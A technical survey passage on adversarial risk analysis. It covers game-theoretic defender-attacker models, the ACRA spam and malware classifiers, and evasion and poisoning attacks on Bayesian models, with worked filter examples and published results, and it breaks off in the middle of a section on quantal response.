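Uncertainty about the attacker makes the commitment problem much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best randomised strategy to commit to against a follower of unknown type, the Bayesian Stackelberg problem, is NP-hard. The method that solved one program per action must now solve one for every way of assigning actions to types. With two actions and 20 types, that is 2²⁰, or about a million programs. Bayesian games with simultaneous moves are no easier in general. Guo and colleagues note that even deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-hard.

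Particular problems can be far easier to solve than these results suggest. In the filter example with 20 possible costs of disguise, an attacker disguises whenever his cost is below 0.4 + 0.1p, so if one type disguises, every type with a lower cost does too. That leaves at most 21 combinations to check instead of about a million.

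## Adversarial risk analysis: forecasting the attacker from the defender's own beliefs

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) lets a defender choose a defence without assuming that the attacker shares her probabilities. She puts her own probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, uses them to forecast his attacks, and picks the defence with the highest expected utility under that forecast. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced the method in 2009, and Ríos Insua and colleagues later proposed it for adversarial machine learning.

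Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate several things the defender does not know. Whether a disguised message gets through depends partly on chance, even after both sides have made their choices. She also does not know what disguise costs the attacker, or how likely he thinks it is to work. Nor does she know whether he maximises his expected utility, looks for an equilibrium or follows some simpler rule. ARA puts probabilities on all of these uncertainties, whereas ordinary risk analysis covers only chance.

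### Forecasting an attacker who sees the defence

Let d be a defence, a an attack and s the outcome, for example whether the message passes. The attacker has a utility function u_A and probabilities p_A for the outcomes. His expected utility from attack a is

ψ_A(d, a) = Σ u_A(d, a, s) · p_A(s | d, a), summed over the outcomes s.

If the defender knew u_A and p_A, she could work out his best attack against each defence, as in a Stackelberg game. Since she does not, she puts a probability distribution F on the pair (u_A, p_A). Her forecast is then

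p(a | d) = the probability, under F, that a maximises ψ_A(d, a),

and she chooses d to

maximise Σ p(a | d) · ψ_D(d, a), summed over the attacks a,

where ψ_D is her own expected utility, from her own utility function and probabilities. In practice, she usually estimates the forecast by Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces exact probabilities with frequencies in a large random sample:

1. Draw a utility function and a set of probabilities for the attacker from F.
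2. For each defence, find the attack that is best for this simulated attacker.
3. Repeat this J times. The share of draws in which attack a is best against defence d is the estimate of p(a | d).
4. For each defence, average her own utility over the forecast attacks and their outcomes, and choose the defence with the highest average.

In the filter example, the only unknown is c, the cost of disguise. Suppose the defender considers every value from 0.3 to 0.8 equally likely, and five draws come out as 0.35, 0.46, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.74. The attacker disguises his message against the lenient filter if c is below 0.5, which is true of two of the five draws, and against the strict filter if c is below 0.4, which is true of one. These shares happen to equal the exact probabilities, 0.4 and 0.2.

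| Filter | Chance of disguise | Loss if plain | Loss if disguised | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

She therefore chooses the strict setting. If she had used only the mean of the distribution, 0.55, she would have chosen the lenient setting and expected a loss of 0.40, whereas her full distribution implies a loss of 0.60. Her uncertainty matters because, as before, being wrongly lenient causes a far larger loss than being wrongly strict.

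When the defender knew that c was 0.45, she could do better still by announcing that she would be lenient just under half the time. Under this distribution, such an announcement no longer helps, because with many possible attackers there is no single point of indifference for her to exploit. If she is lenient with probability p and the attacker knows p, her expected loss is 0.53 + 0.05p + 0.02p², which is lowest at p = 0.

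Banks and colleagues show that analyzing any sequential game of this form as a Bayesian game gives the defender the same best choice as ARA, because a draw from F serves as the attacker's type and F serves as the prior. In this case, ARA adds a way to build the prior by thinking through the attacker's decision.

The difference from the complete-information solution can be large. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an organisation worth €7 million that chooses one of ten protection levels, 0 to 9. Each level costs €50,000 more than the one below. An attack succeeds 50% of the time against level 0, 5% against level 8 and 1% against level 9. The attacker gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. He is risk-seeking, and his utility from a gain of €x million is exp(e·x), where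 a larger e means a stronger taste for risk.

If the defender is sure that e is 1, she expects the attacker to attack any level up to 7 but not level 8, so she buys level 8. Ekin and colleagues then tested 10,000 cases, varying e between 0 and 2 and slightly changing his estimates of success. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25% of these cases, and level 9 in 42%. With e uniform on 0 to 2 and some uncertainty about his estimates, the ARA solution was level 9.

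With a 5% chance of success, an attacker whose e is above about 1.15 will attack level 8, and the defender puts the probability of such an attack at about 0.42. Multiplying that by the 5% chance of losing €7 million gives an expected damage of nearly €150,000, about three times the extra cost of level 9. With a 1% chance of success, no attacker with e up to 2 finds an attack worthwhile. Banks and colleagues criticise game theory for recommending pessimistic and expensive defences, but in both this example and the filter example, ARA leads to the more expensive defence.

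### The regress of beliefs when the attacker cannot see the defence

When both sides choose at the same time, the attacker has to forecast the defence. He chooses a to

maximise Σ π_A(d) · ψ_A(d, a), summed over the defences d,

where π_A(d) is his probability that she will choose d. The defender does not know π_A, so F now has to cover it along with his utilities and outcome probabilities. She could simply write down a distribution for π_A, or she could derive it by imagining how he analyses her decision. For that, she needs the utilities and probabilities that he ascribes to her, and also his idea of what she expects him to do. She can analyse that idea in the same way, and so on without end.

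Banks and colleagues recommend that the defender continue this recursion only while she has real information about the next quantity, then use a non-informative distribution, which favours no value over another. The hierarchy resembles level-k reasoning, in which each player best responds to someone who reasons one step less. Each extra step replaces one unknown forecast with three unknowns: a utility function, a set of outcome probabilities and another forecast.

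In the filter example, let π be the attacker's probability that the filter is lenient. He disguises his message if c is below 0.4 + 0.1π. Since c is again uniform on 0.3 to 0.8, the probability of disguise is 0.2 + 0.2π. If the defender stops here and treats every π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she forecasts disguise with probability 0.3. Her expected loss is 0.55 with the lenient setting and 0.57 with the strict one, so she chooses the lenient setting. This reverses her choice in the sequential game, because a strict setting cannot deter an attacker who cannot see it.

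She did not need to worry about where to stop, because her forecast lies between 0.2 and 0.4 whatever π is, and the strict setting is better only if the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stopping point determines her choice when the attacker's choice depends heavily on what he expects her to do. Suppose she knows that c is 0.44. The attacker then disguises his message if π is above 0.4.

| What she assumes about the attacker | Her forecast of disguise | Her best setting |
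|---|---|---|
| Every π is equally likely | 0.6 | Strict |
| He has worked out that she will be strict | 0 | Lenient |
| He has worked out that she will then be lenient | 1 | Strict |

Each further step reverses the recommendation, and no step is more rational than the one before it. Stopping when information runs out is sensible, but it resolves the defender's choice only if she has some evidence of how far ahead the attacker thinks. Otherwise, her choice depends on how many steps she analyzed. Equilibrium analysis avoids this by requiring the beliefs at every step to agree, which in this case gives a 0.5 probability of disguise and leaves her indifferent between the settings.

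### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Researchers disagreed in the journal *Management Science* about whether a player may stop reasoning before reaching an equilibrium. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should form subjective probabilities, which express her own degrees of belief, for what the others will do and maximise her expected utility. They thought that the search for "solution concepts" such as Nash equilibrium had blurred the distinction between how people should play and how they do play.

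The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), summarizes their central claim that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should assign to the other players' choices. Whether the others are rational, and whether they think she is, are empirical questions, so she should use whatever evidence she has about their behaviour. Levi adds that, on their account, all the players can meet the requirements of Bayesian rationality without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

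John Harsanyi, whose Bayesian games depend on a common prior, replied in the same issue with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1982). He described solution concepts as attempts to define rational action in a game where all players expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Even when players do not expect complete rationality, he argued, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

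The filter example shows how the two sides disagree. Suppose both players know all the payoffs, c is 0.45, and they choose simultaneously. The defender thinks the attacker will disguise his message with probability 0.7. On Kadane and Larkey's view, she should be strict, because her expected loss is 0.73 if she is strict and 0.75 if she is lenient, and she need not justify her belief further. Harsanyi's argument raises the question of why she expects so much disguise. Disguise benefits the attacker only if he thinks she will probably be lenient. But her own belief makes her strict, so she must be expecting him to misjudge her. Kadane and Larkey can answer that people often misjudge each other and that she may have evidence that he will. If she has none, Harsanyi's point is harder to dismiss, because she is assuming for no reason that the attacker will make a mistake.

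Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to reconcile the two views. He let every player assign probabilities to everything, including the other players' choices, and assumed common knowledge that each maximises his expected payoff. If the players also have a common prior, their choices follow a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player who learns only his own action would expect to gain by switching to another.

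In the filter example with c = 0.45, this condition gives four inequalities. A defender who chooses the lenient setting must think a plain message at least as likely as a disguised one, and one who chooses the strict setting must think the reverse. The attacker's two inequalities are similar. Together they force all four combinations of filter and message to have probability 1/4, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium again. So with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, the defender's belief of 0.7 could not be an outside observer's estimate of how often the attacker disguises his messages. But this result depends heavily on the common prior, which ARA drops.

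ARA lies between the two positions. Banks and colleagues trace it to Kadane and Larkey and to Howard Raiffa, who in their view did not explain how to arrive at probabilities for an opponent's actions. ARA supplies a method that uses some of the information Harsanyi wanted to keep. In its standard form, every simulated attacker chooses what is best for him, so an attack that is clearly worse than another under every utility function that F allows has a forecast probability of zero. ARA does not require the attacker's expectations about the defender to be correct, but this matters only when he can't see her defence.

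Harsanyi suggested that equilibrium might serve as a guide to what people do, and the defender can also include this possibility in her forecast. Banks and colleagues' approach lets her assign, for example, a probability of 1/3 each to an attacker who plays an equilibrium, one who does not reason strategically, and one who best responds to a non-strategic defender. Her forecast is then the average of the forecasts for these three attackers.

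### Where the probabilities come from

ARA moves the difficulty from what the players know about each other to the defender's choice of F. Ekin and colleagues suggest leaks, informants and earlier attacks as sources. If she has records of earlier attacks, the simplest forecast is to count them. Banks and colleagues give the formula

p(aᵢ) = (αᵢ + xᵢ) / Σ (αⱼ + xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the number of times that she has seen attack i and αᵢ expresses how common she thought it was beforehand. With α = 1 for both plain and disguised messages, and 3 disguised messages out of 10, she forecasts disguise with probability 4/12, or 0.33.

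Such counts describe attackers who faced the old filter. If she has always been lenient, she can learn from the share of disguised messages how often c is below 0.5, but not how often it is below 0.4, which she needs to judge the strict setting. Modelling the attacker's decision lets her use both numbers correctly, but to get the second she would have to try the strict filter for a while or ask people who know what disguise costs. Even then, the inference works only if the attackers were responding to the filter she was using.

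How much precision she needs depends on the decision. In the sequential filter example, only two features of F matter: the probability α that c is below 0.4, and the probability β that it lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The strict setting has the lower expected loss whenever

2α + 10β > 1.

A β above 0.1 is enough by itself. With c uniform on 0.3 to 0.8, both probabilities are 0.2 and the left side is 2.4. She would still choose the strict setting if she raised the upper end of the range from 0.8 to almost 1.5.

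Her confidence can matter more than her best estimate. Suppose instead that her beliefs about c follow a normal distribution with mean 0.55. With a standard deviation of 0.05, she gives values below 0.5 a probability of about 0.16 and chooses the strict setting. With a standard deviation of 0.03, that probability falls to about 0.05 and she chooses the lenient one. People find it hard to judge whether their own uncertainty is nearer to 0.03 or 0.05, so this sensitivity is a weakness when the true cost may lie close to a threshold.

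Ekin and colleagues propose a sensitivity check in which the defender lists a range of plausible versions of F, solves the problem for each, and finds the most expected utility she could lose by keeping her original choice. If that loss is too large, she gathers more information or switches to a more cautious criterion, such as minimising regret. In their security example, the solution remained level 9 even when the defender was much less certain of the attacker's estimates of success. Banks and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that ARA solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria. The example is a fairly weak test of robustness, though, because it widened the distributions without moving their means.

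ARA also advises only one side. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, regard this as an advantage. The analyst does not have to find strategies that suit both sides, and a solution almost always exists because she only takes averages and finds a maximum. They also count fewer distributions to specify, with n − 1 in a basic simultaneous game with n players, compared with n(n − 1) in a Bayesian game. This count understates the work ARA requires if the defender derives her forecast from the attacker's reasoning, because each step of the regress requires further distributions. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that all versions of ARA take significant effort.

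Because ARA advises only one side, it does not predict the outcome of the contest. In the simultaneous game with c = 0.44, suppose the attacker uses ARA too. He knows nothing about the defender and thinks her two settings equally likely, so he disguises his message. She stops at the first step in the table above and chooses the strict setting. She loses 0.85, and he would have preferred to send a plain message had he known her choice. ARA is therefore of little help to a regulator who wants to know how a whole market of filters and spammers will behave. This may matter less to a defender who has to choose a filter tomorrow, since equilibrium advice could also serve her badly if the attacker did not follow it.

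### Nested simulation and augmented probability simulation

ARA is slow to compute because one simulation runs inside another. For each defence, the computer draws J attackers from F. For each of these attackers and each possible attack, it draws Q outcomes to estimate his expected utility. It then needs a sample of size P for the defender's own expected utility. With |D| defences and |A| attacks, Ekin and colleagues put the total number of draws at

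|D| × [ J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P ].

With 101 defences, 101 attacks, and J, Q and P each set to 1,000, that is about 10 billion. The filter example doesn't need any of this because a simple threshold gives the attacker's best action for every c.

Concha Bielza, Peter Müller and Ríos Insua introduced augmented probability simulation in 1999 for decisions without an opponent, and Ekin and colleagues extended it to games. It replaces the loops over defences and attacks with a random walk. The walk spends time at each defence in proportion to its expected utility, so the defence that it visits most often is the best one. From defence d with outcome s, a step works as follows:

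1. Propose another defence d′, for example a neighbouring one.
2. Draw an attacker from F, find his best attack on d′ with a similar walk over attacks, and draw an outcome s′.
3. Move to d′ with probability min(1, u_D(d′, s′) / u_D(d, s)), and otherwise stay at d.

The utilities must be positive, which the defender can ensure by adding a constant. In the sequential filter example, suppose her utility is 2 minus her loss. Her expected utility is then 1.40 for the lenient setting and 1.47 for the strict one, so the walk spends 49% of its time at the lenient setting and 51% at the strict one. Telling these shares apart would take thousands of steps. Ekin and colleagues therefore draw H outcomes at each step instead of one and multiply their utilities, which makes the time spent at each defence proportional to its expected utility raised to the power H. With H = 50, the walk spends 92% of its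 time at the strict setting.

If the main walk has N steps and each walk over attacks has M, the number of draws before this refinement is N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4. This formula does not include the number of defences or attacks. Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a game in which each side chooses what share of its resources to commit to a server. They increased the sample sizes until 90% of runs found the right answer to the required precision.

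| Precision | Time for Monte Carlo | Time for augmented simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 seconds | 0.240 seconds |
| 0.01 | 13.479 seconds | 2.461 seconds |

Plain Monte Carlo was over 30 times faster than augmented simulation at the coarse precision, where each side had only 11 options, but more than five times slower at the fine one, where each had 101. At a precision of 0.001, it gave no stable answer even with 10 million samples for the defender's problem. Augmented simulation has a drawback too, because H had to rise from 900 at the coarse precision to 6,000 at the fine one. The timings are for the game with complete information. Full ARA multiplies the Monte Carlo work by the number of simulated attackers, so augmented simulation may well save more time there, but these timings do not measure that.

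Ekin and colleagues used augmented simulation for a larger ARA problem, in which a company buys protection against a competitor who may flood its website with traffic. The company chooses among 40 plans, and the competitor can attack for 0 to 30 days. With no protection, the forecast was a 30-day attack. With a plan of 10 gigabits per second, it was a mixture of long and short attacks, because small changes in the assumptions about the competitor changed his best choice. With 15 gigabits per second, the forecast was no attack, and this plan was the company's best choice. Larger plans had almost the same expected utility, so a company unsure of its assumptions about the competitor could choose one for safety with little loss of expected utility.

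## Classifiers built on adversarial risk analysis, and how they were tested

To use ARA in a spam filter, the defender has to forecast how a spammer would alter each message he might start with. When a message arrives, she then has to work out which messages it might have been before an attack. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) presents ACRA, a classifier that does both. It keeps the setting of Dalvi and colleagues, in which the attacker alters only spam and does not tamper with the training data, but drops the assumption that each side knows the other's parameters.

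### The ACRA decision rule

Let x′ be the message that arrives, with + for spam and − for legitimate mail. An ordinary filter such as naive Bayes asks how likely x′ is among spam and among legitimate mail. ACRA replaces the first of these probabilities by a sum over possible originals:

S(x′) = Σ p(x → x′) · p(x | +), summed over all x that a spammer could turn into x′.

Here p(x → x′) is the forecast probability that a spammer who starts with x sends x′. The sum includes x′ itself, because he may leave his message alone. The defender flags the message as spam if

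A · p(+) · S(x′) > B · p(−) · p(x′ | −),

where A is her gain from flagging a spam message rather than delivering it, and B her gain from delivering a legitimate message rather than flagging it. If she knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every forecast probability would be 0 or 1, and this would be Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter.

An invented example with a single word shows the effect. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, that A and B are equal, and that the word "agenda" appears in 10% of unaltered spam and 50% of legitimate mail. A spammer whose message lacks the word adds it with probability α. The word then appears in a fraction 0.1 + 0.9α of spam and is missing from the other 0.9(1 − α), while legitimate mail is still split evenly. The defender therefore flags messages without the word if she expects α to be below 4/9, and flags messages with the word instead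 if she expects α to be above 4/9.

The forecast comes from the usual ARA simulation, run once for each possible original. Each simulated spammer picks the change a with the highest value of

U(delivered, a) − P(a) · [U(delivered, a) − U(caught, a)],

where U is his utility, including the cost of the change, and P(a) is his estimate of the chance that the filter will flag the altered message.

P(a) is the hardest part to specify, because it starts the regress of beliefs that ARA faces whenever the attacker cannot see the defence. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress after one step. They centre P(a) on a rough version of the defender's own probability that the altered message is spam, which they get by setting every forecast probability in the sum to 1. A parameter k between 0 and 1 sets how widely P(a) is spread around that value, and a small k means the defender is confident that she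 knows the attacker's estimate.

### Tests on spam

The main test used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. The filters' only input was which of 54 words each email contained. Naveiro and colleagues trained them on three quarters of the mail and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word. The table combines their results with the figures for clean mail from Rios Insua and colleagues.

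| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | clean | 0.886 | about 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes | attacked | 0.761 | about 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ACRA | attacked | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

The figure of 0.680 that both papers give for the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocks is almost certainly a misprint. It would make the classifier's accuracy on clean mail about 0.51. The accuracies in the table imply a share of about 0.07, and Naveiro and colleagues report 0.066 in a later test on the same collection.

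ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues mention earlier findings that preparing for an adversary can act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. Their more specific explanation is that the simulated spammer loses so little by adding a word that he almost always adds one. ACRA lets through a legitimate message that looks like unaltered spam, because a spammer would have altered it. About 0.028 of the 0.033 gain over naive Bayes on clean mail comes from blocking fewer legitimate messages.

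The one-word example has the same pattern. Suppose the defender expects nearly every spammer to add "agenda", and so flags messages containing it.

| What spammers do | Accuracy of the ordinary filter | Accuracy of the filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| None add the word | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All who lack the word add it | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second filter scores 0.75 on attacked mail, higher than the ordinary filter's 0.70 on clean mail, because disguise has become a sign of spam. But if the spammers do nothing, the second filter scores 0.30. A real filter with 54 words would not fail so badly, since the other words would still help it identify spam. But ACRA's advantage may still depend on spammers altering their mail. Naveiro and colleagues' comparisons do not include ACRA on clean mail. Brückner and colleagues' Nash filter lost accuracy when the sender was passive.

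In tests on three collections of email, ACRA also coped with spammers who could add two words to a message. These tests used a faster version of ACRA that samples half of the possible original messages.

| Collection | Naive Bayes, accuracy | ACRA, accuracy | Naive Bayes, spam missed | ACRA, spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 | 0.601 | 0.187 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.305 |
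| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.057 |

Sampling is useful because the number of possible originals grows quickly with the number of words spammers can add. A message that contains 20 of the 54 words has 21 possible originals if spammers add at most one word, 211 if they add at most two, and about a million if they can add any number. Each original needs its own simulation, and Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 simulated spammers in each.

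In the one-word test, sampling half of the originals lowered ACRA's accuracy only from 0.919 to 0.905 and typically halved the running time. Sampling a tenth of them lowered accuracy to 0.841. Nearly all the extra errors were missed spam, which rose from 18% to 37%, because the sampling rule flags a message only if the estimated sum exceeds the threshold by two standard errors. The standard error is large when the sample is small, so the filter lets more spam through.

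### Attackers who differ from the forecast

In the main test, the defender's beliefs about the spammer were nearly perfect. The spammer gained 5 if his message got through and lost 5 if the filter caught it, and adding a word reduced his utility by 0.5. The defender's distributions for these values had the correct means, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 for the gain and the loss. The test therefore shows that ACRA can exploit good information about an attacker, but not how well it works when that information is wrong.

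Naveiro and colleagues examined this for one quantity, the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught. They added random errors to his estimates and compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treated the assumed estimates as exact. When the errors were small, the two filters performed about equally well if ACRA also assumed small errors, but ACRA did worse if it assumed much more uncertainty than there was. When the errors were large, ACRA did better.

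In this first comparison, the errors came from the family of distributions that ACRA assumes, which favoured it. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with uniformly distributed errors, and ACRA again performed better. Its accuracy stayed above 0.89 in the first comparison and above 0.87 in the second.

These results support the claim that allowing for uncertainty helps when the attacker departs from the model, but the departures were mild. In the first comparison the errors were centred on the defender's own assumption, and in the second they were equally likely to go either way, so she was roughly right on average. The spammer's payoffs and the cost of a word stayed the same, and he still chose the change with the highest expected utility. He also kept to the kind of attack she expected. If a spammer misspells a suspicious word instead of adding an innocent one, his original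 message is not among those that ACRA sums over, however large k is.

### Sampling the possible originals

ACRA needs a generative classifier, which models how each class produces its messages and so supplies p(x | +). Many widely used classifiers are discriminative, which means they estimate the probability of each class directly from the message. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) reports attacks on four undefended classifiers on Spambase. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest accuracy on clean mail and the lowest under attack.

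| Classifier | Clean mail | Attacked mail |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 |

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended ACRA to discriminative classifiers and to more than two classes. Their defender draws a sample x₁ to x_N of possible originals of x′, asks her ordinary classifier about each one, and averages the answers. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she chooses the class y with the highest value of

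(1/N) · [ p(y | x₁) + … + p(y | x_N) ].

The difficulty is to draw originals with the right probabilities, p(x | x′). Gallego and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces a formula for these probabilities with trial and error:

1. Draw an input x from a model of clean data, and draw its class from p(y | x).
2. If the class is malicious, draw a utility function and beliefs for the attacker and work out his best change to x. If it is benign, leave x as it is.
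3. Compare the result with x′. Keep x if they match, and otherwise discard it and start again.

An input x is kept with probability p(x′ | x), so the kept inputs appear in proportion to p(x′ | x) · p(x). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the required probability, p(x | x′).

This works badly when inputs have many features, because a match requires all of them to agree. If each feature of a simulated input agrees with x′ independently with probability 0.9, then 28% of attempts match with 12 features, but only about one in 3,000 with 76. For an image with 784 pixels, the probability of a match is around 10⁻³⁶. The defender can accept near matches instead, but these also become rarer as the number of features grows. She can also compare only a few summary statistics. In this example, allowing one mismatch among 12 chosen features raises the acceptance rate to 66%. However, she then ignores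 the other features when judging the match, so the sample only approximates p(x | x′).

Gallego and colleagues tested the method on malware. Their data contained trojans, adware, viruses and benign Windows programs. Each program had 76 yes-or-no features, such as whether it used a given system function. An undefended classifier using multiclass logistic regression classified 69% of unmodified programs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, 51% with two, 45% with three and 42% with four.

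The tests covered only an attacker who changed at most one feature. The defender compared the simulated result with the program she received, looking at the 12 most influential features. The undefended classifier scored 0.68 on clean programs and 0.52 on attacked ones. The defended classifier scored 0.66 on attacked programs, recovering most of the loss.

A simpler defence, which treated every program one feature away from x′ as an equally likely original, also scored 0.52. Averaging over nearby programs therefore did not help by itself, and the gain came from the model of the attacker. But this model was again close to the truth, because the defender's distributions centred on the attacker's actual utilities and beliefs. The experiment did not test how well the defence works with a poor model of the attacker.

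### Moving the work to training

Sampling originals for every new input is too slow for images. Gallego and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, for classifiers whose output changes smoothly with their parameters, such as neural networks. It simulates attacks during training, so the defender only has to predict the attacked input x′ from a known original x, which is much easier than working back from x′ to x.

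For each training input x with label y and its attacked version x′, the method adjusts the parameters β to

maximise log p(y | x, β) + log p(y | x′, β) − |f(x) − f(x′)| − |log p(x | β) − log p(x′ | β)|.

The first two terms reward the right label on both versions. The third keeps the network's raw scores f similar across the two versions, and the fourth keeps the versions about equally probable as inputs. After training, the defender classifies each input directly, without trying to recover its original version.

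Gallego and colleagues justify this by arguing that training makes p(x | x′) and p(x′ | x) nearly equal. That follows from Bayes' rule if x is as probable before an attack as x′ is after one. The fourth term instead equalises the probabilities of x and x′ as clean inputs, which is slightly different. The argument is therefore a heuristic, and the evidence for the method comes from its test results.

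Ordinary adversarial training trains on the worst alteration the defender can find, whereas this method accounts for uncertainty about both the attack and what the attacker knows. The simulated attacker repeatedly changes the image in the direction that makes the true label less likely, but with random noise, a random step size and a random number of steps. Because he may not know the defender's exact network, he attacks networks with parameters drawn at random from those that fit the data.

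The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Gallego and colleagues compared three versions of a small network: undefended, adversarially trained, and trained with their method. The network trained with their method was the most accurate under both gradient-based attacks they tried. They also measured how far the average log-probability of the test images changed under attack, which the fourth term was meant to limit. The change was 2.204 for the undefended network, 1.763 after adversarial training and 0.070 after training with their method.

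Gallego Alcalá later tried a simpler version on Spambase, training on equal amounts of clean and attacked data without the two similarity terms. His logistic regression and neural network reached accuracies of 0.946 and 0.960 on attacked mail, higher than the 0.931 and 0.937 that the undefended versions reached on clean mail. He attributes the improvement to regularisation, but the classifiers may also have learned to recognise the simulated attack, much as the absence of disguise is a sign of legitimate mail in ACRA.

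In the image tests, the defender had trained against attackers who did not know the network exactly, then faced attackers who did. The mismatch is partial because both kinds of attacker follow the gradient and make small changes to many pixels. Success against them is therefore little evidence that the defence would work against the blurred and cropped logos that Apruzzese and colleagues found on real phishing pages.

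### Attacks on Bayesian models

All of these defences treat the attacker in a Bayesian way. A model can also be Bayesian in the more familiar sense that it keeps a probability distribution (the posterior) over its own parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives evidence against some researchers' suggestion that this averaging alone protects a model from attack.

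Their attacker changes an input x to x′, within a distance ε, to move the model's average prediction towards a target G. He solves

minimise ‖ E[g(x′, y)] − G ‖² subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where the average E runs over the model's uncertainty about y, and g is the quantity that he wants to influence, for example the predicted price of a house. He needs no formula for the average, because he can estimate it and its gradient from random samples of the model's parameters and predictions. In a second type of attack, he tries to reshape the whole predicted distribution, including its spread.

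On a data set of California house values, the attacker tried to push each prediction to twice the average value in the training data. The typical distance from this target was 2.27 without an attack, 0.36 with ε = 0.2 and 0.025 with ε = 0.5. A model of energy use in buildings was harder to move, with distances of 5.96, 4.94 and 3.52 in the same three cases.

The attacks on uncertainty are more worrying for a defender who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and then tested it on both digits and letters. Without an attack, it was much less certain about the letters, as it should be. Small changes to the images made it uncertain about digits, and somewhat larger ones made it confident about letters. At ε = 0.5, the difference in certainty between digits and letters had almost disappeared.

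These attackers mostly knew the whole model, but further tests on a model of wine quality suggest that an attack can work with less knowledge. An attacker who had the training data but did not know the network's structure did almost as well as one who knew everything. With only a third of the data, this attacker did worse but still got closer to the target than one who had only the less informative measurements.

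These experiments show that modelling uncertainty about parameters does not replace modelling uncertainty about the attacker. The posterior describes the uncertainty about parameters that remains after training on clean data, but an attacker chooses an input according to how the model will respond to it. The results do not show that ACRA would fail, because the models tested did not include an attacker.

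Poisoning threatens the ARA classifiers more directly, because ACRA and both of its successors assume clean training data. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who adds no false records and only deletes or repeats true ones. Let wᵢ be the number of times that record Xᵢ appears after the attack, so that 0 means deletion and 1 means no change. The posterior becomes

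π_w(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) · Π π(Xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ,

where π(θ) is the defender's prior for the parameters θ. The attacker chooses whole numbers wᵢ to bring this posterior as close as possible to a target of his own, with a limit B on the total number of deletions and repetitions.

Carreau and colleagues show that the problem is convex if the weights wᵢ can be fractions, so any local optimum is also global. The slope for each record is its average log-likelihood under the current posterior minus its average log-likelihood under the target. The attacker therefore removes records that fit the current posterior better than the target and repeats those that fit the target better. He then rounds the weights to whole numbers.

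A few changes can have a large effect on a small sample. Suppose that 4 of 10 spam messages in the training data contain "agenda". Starting from a uniform prior, the defender estimates the word's frequency in spam at 5/12, or 0.42. If the attacker deletes two of the messages with the word and repeats two of those without it, the defender's estimate falls to 3/12, or 0.25, even though every remaining message is genuine.

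Rios Insua and colleagues describe how ARA could in principle deal with poisoning. The defender would average her decision over the clean training sets that an attacker might have altered to produce hers, as well as over the possible originals of each message. This is far harder than listing the possible originals of a message, because there are about 10²³ ways to delete 10 records from 1,000, and she would have to give probabilities to records she has never seen.

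## Attackers who make mistakes: quantal response

In the standard form of adversarial risk analysis, the defender may be unsure what an attacker wants, but she assumes that he picks the attack that suits him best. Real attackers misjudge their chances, get bored and overlook options. Quantal response models allow for this by making better actions more likely than worse ones but never certain. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) trace the idea to experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds and made mistakes mostly when the difference was small. In a game, the corresponding difference is between expected payoffs, so players are less likely to make a mistake the more expected payoff it would lose them.

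### The logit rule

Most applications use the logit rule. Against a defence d, the attacker chooses attack a with probability

q(a | d) = exp(λ · u(a, d)) / Σ exp(λ · u(b, d)), summed over all attacks b,

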